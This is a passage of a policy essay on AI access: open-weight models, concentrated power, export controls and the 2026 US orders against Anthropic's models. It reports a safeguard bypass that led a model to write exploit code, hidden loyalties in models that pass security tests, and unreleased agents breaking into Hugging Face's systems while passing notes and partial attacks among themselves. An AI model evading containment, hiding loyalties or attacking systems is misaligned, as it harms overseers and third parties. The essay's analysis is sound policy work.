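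Foreign supply is a bigger problem for AI controls than it was for encryption controls. In 1996 American companies dominated the market for finished products, so most of the world lacked whatever they left out. In 2026 the strongest open-weight models come from China. Controls can also create foreign competitors. A presidential advisory committee found in 1998 that encryption companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had gained from the American rules. Lawfare reports that a Japanese laboratory, Sakana, now advertises a model as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Still, companies that want to sell abroad have a reason to say that controls are futile. Baker recalls that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's claim that key escrow would ruin foreign sales.

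The Bernstein ruling offers open-weight developers less protection than they might hope. Patel's reasoning depended on code being a language, and programmers do read source code to learn how something works. Nobody reads a model's trillion weights for their meaning, so a court could easily find them functional rather than expressive. A paper explaining how to train a model would have a much better claim to protection.

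Computing power gives governments a means of control they lacked in the 1990s. Zimmermann could write PGP without a data centre, but training a frontier model takes vast numbers of advanced chips. The National Research Council observed at the time that governments could control encryption hardware much as they controlled traditional munitions, but that software was harder to control. According to a second Just Security article, controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

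AI controls would also have to slow down more determined people. The NSA benefited from foreigners who never thought about encryption, whereas someone planning an attack with AI is looking for a tool and will take some trouble to get one. PGP offers advocates of restriction some support, since it was free but hard to use and most people did without it for years, though that kind of obstacle lasts only until somebody makes the tool easy to use.

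The comparison between encryption and AI is weakest on what each technology does. Encryption mostly protects the person who uses it. There are exceptions, such as ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files, but police and spies mainly complained that they could no longer listen in. Once strong encryption was free to spread, defenders could stay ahead by using longer keys. AI that finds software flaws doesn't guarantee defenders a similar advantage, and whether it helps them more than attackers depends on the specific capability. Corgea grants that a model with its safeguards defeated could give an attacker a new ability.

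The worst plausible harm from AI is also much larger than from encryption. The privacy activist John Perry Barlow believed that Clinton and Gore supported encryption controls because they feared terrorists would use encryption to hide a nuclear plot. Even then, the terrorists would still have had to obtain the plutonium. A model that taught somebody to make a dangerous virus would supply part of the weapon. Delaying that might be well worth it, even if the delay were too short to justify weakening everyone's web browser.

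## Why does the danger of concentrated power lead people to spread access?

Zimmermann feared a government that could watch its opponents' every move. Whoever controls the most capable AI might also use it to do the work of soldiers, officials and employees. Rulers and company owners have always depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to cooperate, but if they no longer need those people, they can go ahead despite a refusal.

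People who worry about concentrated power usually propose spreading AI so widely that nobody has much more of it than everyone else. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), quotes Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Spreading access works much better against some forms of concentrated power than against others. It helps customers who depend on a few suppliers the most, and workers whom AI replaces the least.

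### Coups with few human supporters

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They identify three ways AI would make this easier.

The first is an AI workforce that never refuses orders. A coup normally needs soldiers who will follow illegal orders and officials who will keep working afterwards. A head of state who had replaced them with AI systems loyal only to him would not need their support. Wide access does little to prevent this, since citizens with good models of their own still have no army. Publishing a model's weights may even help him, because a government with its own copy can train the model not to refuse illegal orders.

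A subtler danger is that the head of an AI project could secretly build systems loyal to him, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later carry out a coup. Open weights let outsiders look for such loyalties rather than take the developer's word. However, a loyalty that affects a model's behavior only in rare circumstances is hard to find even with the weights, and the army may be using a different model from the one the developer published.

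The case for wider access is strongest against the third danger, exclusive access. Senior people in a company or government could reserve for themselves AI systems with superhuman skill at hacking, persuasion, planning or designing weapons, and use them to gain power until they could take over. The legislature, the courts and the opposition would have a better chance of noticing and resisting this if they had comparable systems. But a developer that publishes last year's model while privately using a much better one keeps most of its advantage.

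Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse by insiders, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share the most capable ones with several independent parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. A developer could follow the recommendations for AI projects without publishing any weights.

### Workers whom nobody needs

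Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, describe a slower danger that requires no plot. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. A state that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to build schools and run honest courts, because educated people with secure property earn more. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, most of that reason disappears, and workers lose their power to bargain.

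The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to govern their people badly. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, but nearly three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A government that can fund itself from oil or minerals gains little from a productive population. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, since oil runs out and still takes some workers to extract.

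The comparison supports a weaker conclusion than they draw from it. They quote two political scientists, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person (slightly over $8,000) and had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 by 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Norway found oil after it had become a stable democracy, and its people have benefited greatly. Resource income removes one reason for governments to look after their people, but whether they still do so depends on politics.

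Drago and Laine accept this, but they point out that few states are governed as well as Norway. They also doubt that rulers' fear of revolt, which helps explain the Gulf's welfare states, would survive AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. They suggest checking for the curse by tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies and their customers. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If AI taxes supplied as large a share as oil does in those two countries, governments would depend much less on people's work.

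Drago and Laine's hope for wide access rests partly on ancient history. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Drago and Laine want AI to spread like iron. They favour tools that make people more productive, models that a small business can easily adapt to its own knowledge, and eventually AI systems that ordinary people own. Open models help by pushing prices down. Otherwise, Drago and Laine worry, an employer could easily afford an AI that does a skilled job for $20,000 a year, but the person it replaced could not.

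However, spreading iron swords made more people matter because each sword needed a soldier to carry it, whereas an AI worker doesn't need a person to operate it. Cheaper AI also makes people cheaper to replace, and an employer who can run a model doesn't need an employee who offers only a copy of the same model. Publishing weights therefore does little for workers' bargaining power unless people can still add something to the model's work or earn a living from AI they own. Drago and Laine want tools for workers to prolong the period in which people are useful, so that ownership can spread and political institutions have time to adapt. They don't claim that these tools are a permanent fix.

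### Dependence on a few suppliers

A firm can depend heavily on an AI company even if AI hasn't replaced any of its employees. A firm that has built its business on one closed model has to accept the developer's prices and rules, and it may have to rebuild if the developer withdraws the model.

Open-weight models limit what a closed developer can charge a firm, even if the firm never downloads one. Suppose a closed model's answer is worth $1.00 to the firm, while an open model's answer is worth $0.80 and costs $0.05 to produce. The firm can gain $0.75 by using the open model, so the closed developer can charge at most $0.25. Without the open model, it could charge almost $1.00. If the closed developer then releases a model whose answers are worth $2.00, and the open model doesn't improve, it can charge up to $1.25. Lasting protection therefore requires somebody to keep paying to train new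 open models.

Reliance on a few suppliers is also a security problem. If most hospitals use the same closed model, one outage, break-in or undiscovered flaw can affect all of them at once. Running their own copies of an open model protects hospitals if a company fails, but not if the model they all use has a flaw. Bostrom warned that openness could lead developers to build on the same code, making AI systems more alike and more likely to share a flaw. If half the hospitals ran their own copies of one open model, nobody could repair all the copies at once.

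### The letter of July 2026

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to policymakers dated 24 July, centres on these arguments about suppliers and security. It came out a week after the unveiling of Kimi K3 rattled investors and policymakers, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026). The letter does not mention China or Moonshot.

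The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They say that competition prevents the gains from AI from going to only a few, and that customers who hold the weights keep control of their data and aren't locked in to one provider. They also argue that outsiders can't see how a closed model fails, and that relying on a few such models creates "a small number of single points of failure". Amodei disputed another of their claims, that open models help defenders against cyberattacks, three days later.

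The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control after release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose prohibition and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for fraud but poor for an engineered epidemic, because waiting for demonstrated harm would mean waiting until the epidemic had happened. The letter does not mention biological weapons, which are the strongest example in favor of restricting access. The signatories object only to "premature" restrictions, which leaves room for later ones, but they do not say what would make a restriction timely.

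They ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also defend distillation as a normal technique, but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying from closed models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) found this the one surprising part of the letter.

The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM, the French developer Mistral, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Willison reported 235 on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the same letter with a longer list of names, lists more than 270 as of 3 August, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI and SpaceX.

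In *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, Forlini (2026) was openly sceptical of the companies' motives. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and its large customers OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to depend on it less. Replit builds its coding service on other companies' models and wants cheaper ones. Its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". OpenAI may mainly want to keep the government from deciding which models companies can offer. Bostrom described an incentive like Nvidia's in 2017, when he wrote that a firm can profit from ideas anyone may copy if it owns something they make more valuable.

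The signatories' commercial interests may explain what they left out. Those interests don't make their argument wrong, and Google and OpenAI also sell closed models that compete with open ones. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power that other companies use for AI. The letter welcomes competition in chips and cloud services, yet its proposed remedy, more computing power for startups and researchers, would probably mean buying more from some of the signatories.

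### Konwinski's research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, made a more careful argument under his own name. Both companies signed the letter, so he isn't disinterested either. He grants in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons, and that centralising access can therefore seem reasonable. He objects that a handful of private companies then decide who may work at the frontier and which research they may do, which he calls a "permissioned frontier". He argues that "good intentions are not a governance system", though he thinks many of the people who run these companies are thoughtful.

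His precedent is the internet. Telephone and computing companies had strong reasons to make it a closed system, but Vint Cerf helped to design protocols that let different networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed a web on which anyone could build. People created whole industries on it without needing permission. The comparison is a useful reminder that openness depended on particular people's decisions, but a less useful guide to the effects of publishing a frontier model, since a protocol costs almost nothing to reproduce and cannot give someone step-by-step help with making a virus.

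Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a research commons in which scientists from universities and companies would share frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. Governments, philanthropists and industry would pay for it. He admits that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories, which he says now spend billions of dollars to produce a new frontier model, but he hopes that having fewer resources would lead its members to methods that richer laboratories overlook. He does not say who would choose the members, or what they would do with a model that was too dangerous to publish. Someone would still have to control access to the commons, though they could be accountable to more people than a company's shareholders.

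### Whoever has the most chips

Konwinski and the letter's signatories both ask for computing power because weights are of little use without it. This is the main objection to open weights as a remedy for concentrated power, since anyone may download a model, but whoever has the most chips can run the most copies. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay later adapted for *The Intelligence Curse*, argues that replacing labour with AI further entrenches existing powers, and that the capital that matters includes data centres as well as money.

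The table shows what happens when a developer publishes its weights, assuming that each copy needs eight chips. All the numbers are invented.

| Holder | Chips | Copies before release | Copies after release | Share after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 200,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 28.5% |
| A cloud company | 400,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 57.1% |
| A government | 100,000 | 0 | 12,500 | 14.3% |
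| A university | 800 | 0 | 100 | 0.1% |
| A hospital | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.001% |

Before the release, the developer controls every copy, and the others can use the model only on its terms. Afterwards, it has less than a third of the copies. The developer has lost real control, but most of it has gone to organisations that were already powerful.

Bostrom predicted that if everyone has the same algorithms, access to computing power will matter more, so influence over the future will follow existing wealth and political power more closely. He saw some advantages in this. Computing power is fairly widely distributed, including between countries, and governments have some control over it. Somebody might reasonably prefer that existing governments, elites and ordinary people share control in proportion to the power they already have, rather than leave it to whichever laboratory happened to make a breakthrough.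 That is a considerable improvement for a person who fears a coup by an AI company, but it offers much less to people who have little wealth or power to begin with.

Defenders of open weights reply that many uses need only one copy of a model. A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own machines, or a newspaper investigating the company that made the model, does not have to match a cloud company's 50,000 copies. Defenders add that people can also rent chips and change providers. Drago and Laine put some hope in confidential computing, which lets customers verify that a data centre's owner cannot read their work, and eventually in a suitable chip in every home. They acknowledge that such chips are still very expensive, and that large providers can run models more cheaply because they pool many users' requests.

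Each extra copy may also add less value than the one before. If the value of an AI workforce grew with the square root of its size, the cloud company's 50,000 copies would be worth about 224 times as much as the hospital's single copy, instead of 50,000 times. Drago and Laine similarly say that whether richer organisations with better AI crush everyone else depends on whether each further gain in intelligence brings larger or smaller returns. Nobody knows which, and it probably differs between activities. A small firm may need only so much bookkeeping, but an army or a research programme might keep benefiting from more copies.

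The chip objection therefore shows that open weights protect people's independence better than they equalise power, not that they are useless against concentrated power. It is still a problem for advocates of release, because a shortage of chips could reduce the benefits of publishing a model more than the dangers. One running copy may be enough to help somebody plan an attack, while standing up to a government or a giant company could take thousands. However, the largest models need more hardware than most lone attackers have.

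### A closer race

Bostrom also thought that openness had a serious drawback. He wrote before the dispute over open weights and mostly had in mind the prompt publication of source code, algorithms and research. Developers who share these are less likely to get far ahead of each other. That makes it harder for one of them to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, but it also makes the race to build it closer.

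In a close race, a careful developer has fewer choices. Bostrom imagines an advanced system that needs six months of extra work to make it controllable after the rest of it is finished. A developer with a two-year lead could do this work and stay ahead, but one with a three-month lead would have to skip it or let a less careful rival overtake it. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that at least one will skip the work. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Open-weight models followed the frontier so closely in 2026 that a six-month pause could have used up most or all of a leading developer's advantage over them.

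Publishing only a model's weights should tighten the race less than publishing the methods used to build it, because recipients get a finished model but not the knowledge needed to build a better one. They can still train the model further or learn from its answers, so publishing weights has some effect.

Openness could even help a small group to take control. When every group has to make all the discoveries itself, a large laboratory's chance of winning is more than proportional to its size. If groups share their work, however, the winner may be whoever adds the last idea, and a group with 1% of the researchers might have about a 1% chance of finding it. If enough chips were already available to exploit that idea, even a tiny group could jump ahead. Bostrom did not know whether ideas or hardware would be the bottleneck. Judging by the billions that Konwinski cites, the bottleneck for now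 seems to be mostly hardware and money, which favours those who already have them.

Bostrom himself preferred partial openness. He thought developers should let outsiders contribute to their safety work and supervise their plans and goals. That would help expose anyone abusing exclusive access to a powerful system, without giving every competitor the means to catch up.

### Authoritarian states and Chinese models

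When a company publishes a model's weights, dictators can download them too. They could use the model to replace officials and police who might refuse an order. American releases add fairly little for the Chinese government, because Chinese companies already make the strongest open-weight models. Smaller dictatorships that could never train such a model have more to gain.

Drago and Laine favor spreading AI, but they say in a footnote that restricting the AI capabilities of totalitarian states reduces the risk of concentrated power. Once the weights are public, the main way left to do that is to restrict chips, which brings them close to Amodei's position. Relying on chip restrictions also means that the chip objection applies to both sides. A government with few chips cannot run enough copies of a model to replace its police, just as its opponents cannot run enough to resist them, though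 a dictator will usually have more money for chips.

China's lead in open models raises a different problem. A company that replaces its American supplier with Kimi or GLM depends on the model's developer, Moonshot or Z.ai, for the next version, and the Chinese government could tell the developer to stop publishing its models. A model might also have a political bias or a hidden loyalty. Users can keep the copies they already have and retrain them to remove the biases they find, but they may never find a well-hidden loyalty.

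The best reply is to have strong open models from more countries. An American ban on Chinese models would have reduced the choice. The letter's signatories also want more open models, but they want the United States to lead in building them. That may do little to reassure a European or Indian reader who fears dependence on a foreign power.

### How misuse could concentrate power

People who mainly fear concentrated power have their own reason to prevent misuse. Drago and Laine expect that if AI had clearly helped in a large terrorist attack, governments would move dramatically towards centralising control of AI. They argue that powers taken in a crisis tend to outlast it. They raise this objection to Bostrom's panopticon and to proposals for a single national AI project. They also point out that Lenin's followers expected the state to wither away after a temporary dictatorship.

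For this reason, the first step in their plan is to make catastrophes less likely without central control. Besides the biological defences that Toner also favours, they want cities to monitor wastewater for new diseases and programmers to use AI to rewrite old, insecure software. They think societies could then safely let AI spread. But models may spread before such defences are ready, and a release that leads to a catastrophe in the meantime could cause the concentration of power it was supposed to prevent.

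## How have companies and governments used their power over access?

Governments can take control of access to AI even when there has been no catastrophe. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, and within hours no customer anywhere could use them. Over the following months, US and Chinese officials and AI companies faced several more decisions about who should have powerful models.

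### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners in Project Glasswing. The order came in a letter in which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States.

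The order did not restrict Americans, but it took effect immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everybody. If it had already collected its customers' passports, it could have kept serving Americans, but its customers would have had less privacy. Business customers had a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned them that an internal tool could break the rules by passing a foreign employee's request to a restricted model.

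| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | A small number of Glasswing partners | Anthropic |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | The Commerce Department barred foreigners, and Anthropic cut off everyone else |
| 26 June | No customers | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies | The Commerce Department |
| 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, with more to follow | Anthropic, in consultation with the government |

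The security concern came from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version of what followed. David Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

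Anthropic gave a very different account. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws as minor and previously known. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, the bypass added almost no risk, and the order protected almost nobody from it.

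Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has offered little evidence against it. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of the department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers had tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

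Officials may not have known on 12 June how far the bypass went, and they could reverse the suspension at any time. Those are reasonable grounds for a pause of a few days, but much weaker grounds for keeping Fable 5 from the public for nearly three weeks. The order also cut off people who were using Mythos 5 to repair software.

Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three conditions Anthropic accepted: finding and addressing security risks, working with the government on protocols for these and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. It promised the government early access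 to its most capable new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them. The order changed Anthropic's relationship with the government more than it limited what attackers could do.

Many people contested the ban. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick for the ban's legal and factual basis, and whether unrestricted models had the same ability. A customer sued. Some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it was a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. But access returned through private negotiation, and it is unclear whether any of these challenges sped that up. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement anyway, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

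Anthropic was also in a poor position to resist. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the company was preparing to go public and that open hostility with the administration could have spoiled the share sale. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment, but nobody can rule that out when officials can shut down one company's product on evidence that outsiders can't examine.

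Days before the June order, Amodei had asked for the government to have a similar power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The order included neither the outside assessors nor the protection.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

American export rules cover technical information as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Officials can also require one company to get a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first making a public rule. They had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China before they used one against Anthropic. Kessler said the letter did not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

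These rules probably don't cover people who only send questions to a model, because they never receive the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat an answer as a release of the model's technology. The Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department also cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries.

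The government could reply that a hosted model does leak its technology, because a competitor can distil it by collecting enough of its answers. The essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, a model's answers should not count as a release of its technology just because they can be used to distil it.

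Rozenshtein also discusses the theory that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build or use controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. This could justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all questions from foreigners only if Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous requests from the rest, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought the existing rules did not cover it.

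Loveless puts the government's case more sympathetically in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and if officials believe a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and assess the technical merits later. That is a good argument for having an emergency power, but it doesn't show that Congress has granted this one. The department's position is much stronger for the model weights, and therefore for foreign employees who handle them.

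The lawsuit that might have settled the question ended early. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes legal software, asked a court in Washington on 23 June to vacate the order, The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Officials had used a doubtful power, obtained concessions and withdrawn the order before a judge could rule on it, so they can try the same thing again.

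The rules also exempt software that is already widely available, so the department would have had a much weaker case against an open-weight model. It would also have had no practical way to switch off existing copies. With a hosted model, both the state and the developer can intervene. That helps in an emergency, but it also gives a foreign hospital or ministry good reason to prefer weights it can keep.

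### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary framework

While Anthropic was still negotiating, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first such request before an American model's launch. According to Quartz (2026), the first group had 20 partners, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company objected to making this arrangement the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users who need them.

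GPT-5.6 became generally available on 9 July, after further testing by CAISI. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 8 July denied that the government had cleared the model, saying "no such permission is required or granted". He cited the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June. The order set up a voluntary process in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with officials. It states that nothing in the section on this process authorises mandatory licensing.

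That sentence limits only what officials may do under that section of the order. It left in place the Commerce Department's older powers, which the department used against Anthropic ten days later. Kessler, more candid than the White House, told the House committee that his bureau could restrict the models of any company that bypassed the voluntary process, and that companies now knew this. When OpenAI agreed to the limited release, its main competitor's newest models were still under export controls, so although OpenAI could have refused, its choice was not very free.

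In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials had begun deciding which organisations would receive new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. One source said the government would do this through Gold Eagle, its new clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws. Another said companies would need explicit approval for each partner. The White House again denied giving approvals. The sources were anonymous, but their account fits a letter Lutnick had already signed. On 26 June he allowed some organisations to use Mythos 5 again, attached a list of them and reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

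Some people who worry about AI companies may welcome this, since voters can remove a government but not a chief executive. But voters can only judge a policy they can see, and on 4 August officials showed the finished framework to a few large companies and told them it would stay unpublished. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published that day, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using classified tests.

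The framework leaves out open-weight models and doesn't restrict them after release, which is roughly what the signatories of July's open letter wanted. But smaller and open developers feared that customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have the government's approval, and some did not know whether they could submit a model (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public.

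For people who fear misuse, the framework exempts the wrong models. If testing misses a problem in a closed model, the developer can withdraw it, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release. Officials may have recognized this. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, they told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the reviews to open-weight models.

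### Chinese open-weight models

The US government has been far more hesitant to restrict Chinese models than Anthropic's. In 2025 it considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios. The Commerce Department also considered putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have blocked American access without a licence. After Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, officials revived the idea of a ban. Uko (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that a ban would be almost impossible to enforce against weights that anyone can download. Officials also discussed milder measures, such as cybersecurity warnings and limits on government purchasing, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

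By late November, the Trump administration had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. It was instead considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, would have to say that Alibaba's Qwen powers its customer service agent. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the rule as a way to discourage use of Chinese models without angering industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support inside the administration.

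Disclosure would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals would not disclose which models they use. It addresses the fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese suppliers, and could help somewhat by letting customers and investors know how much those companies depend on them. The dependence is already substantial. The three most used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace that tracks model use, were all Chinese. Even a US government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

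This case shows that a government's power over access can be checked. Officials with strong security concerns and several legal tools held back for months because many companies wanted the models and a ban would probably have failed. In Congress, two Republican committee chairmen began investigating American companies' use of Chinese AI. The checks protected a product that large companies wanted to keep buying, but they would not necessarily protect a small or unpopular developer. The restraint may not last, since Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the government could sanction Chinese companies that had stolen American technology through distillation.

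### China's draft export controls

Americans who rely on Chinese models also depend on Beijing to allow their export. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or APIs. The American order against Anthropic, by contrast, cut foreigners off from a service while the weights stayed where they were.

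The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The exemption gives up little control, because the Chinese government could not recall those models anyway. The licensing matters more, because if the final rules require even a simplified licence for new weights, officials will be able to delay or refuse the export of the next Kimi or GLM model. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one purpose of the controls is to prevent misuse, which is also the reason the US government gives for its own controls.

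Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026). It is too early to say how officials will use the power. They could hold back models that fail safety tests, which would make open releases safer, or withhold models from countries that displease them. Foreign users can't vote in China and have little standing to object.

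### Models that stay inside the company

A developer can also withhold a model from everyone outside the company. Axios reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026), that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

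Keeping a model internal is the most complete form of restriction. The number of people who could misuse it falls from many millions to a few thousand employees at most, whom the company can vet and watch. Outsiders cannot look for ways past its safeguards or distil it. To use it, they would have to steal the weights or recruit an insider.

Withholding a model also leaves everyone else further behind. If a company releases a model three months after finishing it, its customers are three months behind its staff. If it never releases the model, they must wait for an open-weight equivalent, which will probably take longer than usual because open developers can't train on the model's answers. Meanwhile, the company can use the model to build the next one. If that let it work one and a half times as fast as outsiders (an invented figure), it would gain another six months' worth of progress on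 them every year. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that this kind of exclusive access could help a small group take power, and it could arise even if the company was honestly trying to be careful.

Keeping a model internal also does not make it safe, as Anthropic acknowledged in its response to Axios. The company said it might slow down or hold back, and OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the breach to tests of an unreleased model, to which no outsider had access. During the tests, agents struggling with their tasks began leaving notes for one another and sharing partial attacks.

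Outsiders can do little to contest a decision to keep a model internal, because they may not know that the model exists. The public learned of this debate because employees talked to a reporter. The August framework would help outsiders little, because its government review takes place in the 30 days before a planned release, and a model that the company never intends to release might never be reviewed. The framework does limit employees' access to a model during the review, which is unusual, since most proposals ignore what companies do with their own models.

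## Would many rival AI systems keep one another in check?

Outsiders can't test a model that a company keeps to itself, but a rival with an equally capable model might detect what the private model does and defend against it. That is much of the appeal of a multipolar world, one with several comparably powerful AI systems or owners. If none of them can act without the others noticing and resisting, people don't have to trust any one of them completely. This works only if the rivals don't all fail in the same way, and if they watch each other rather than fight, collude or race.

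### Rivals as watchdogs

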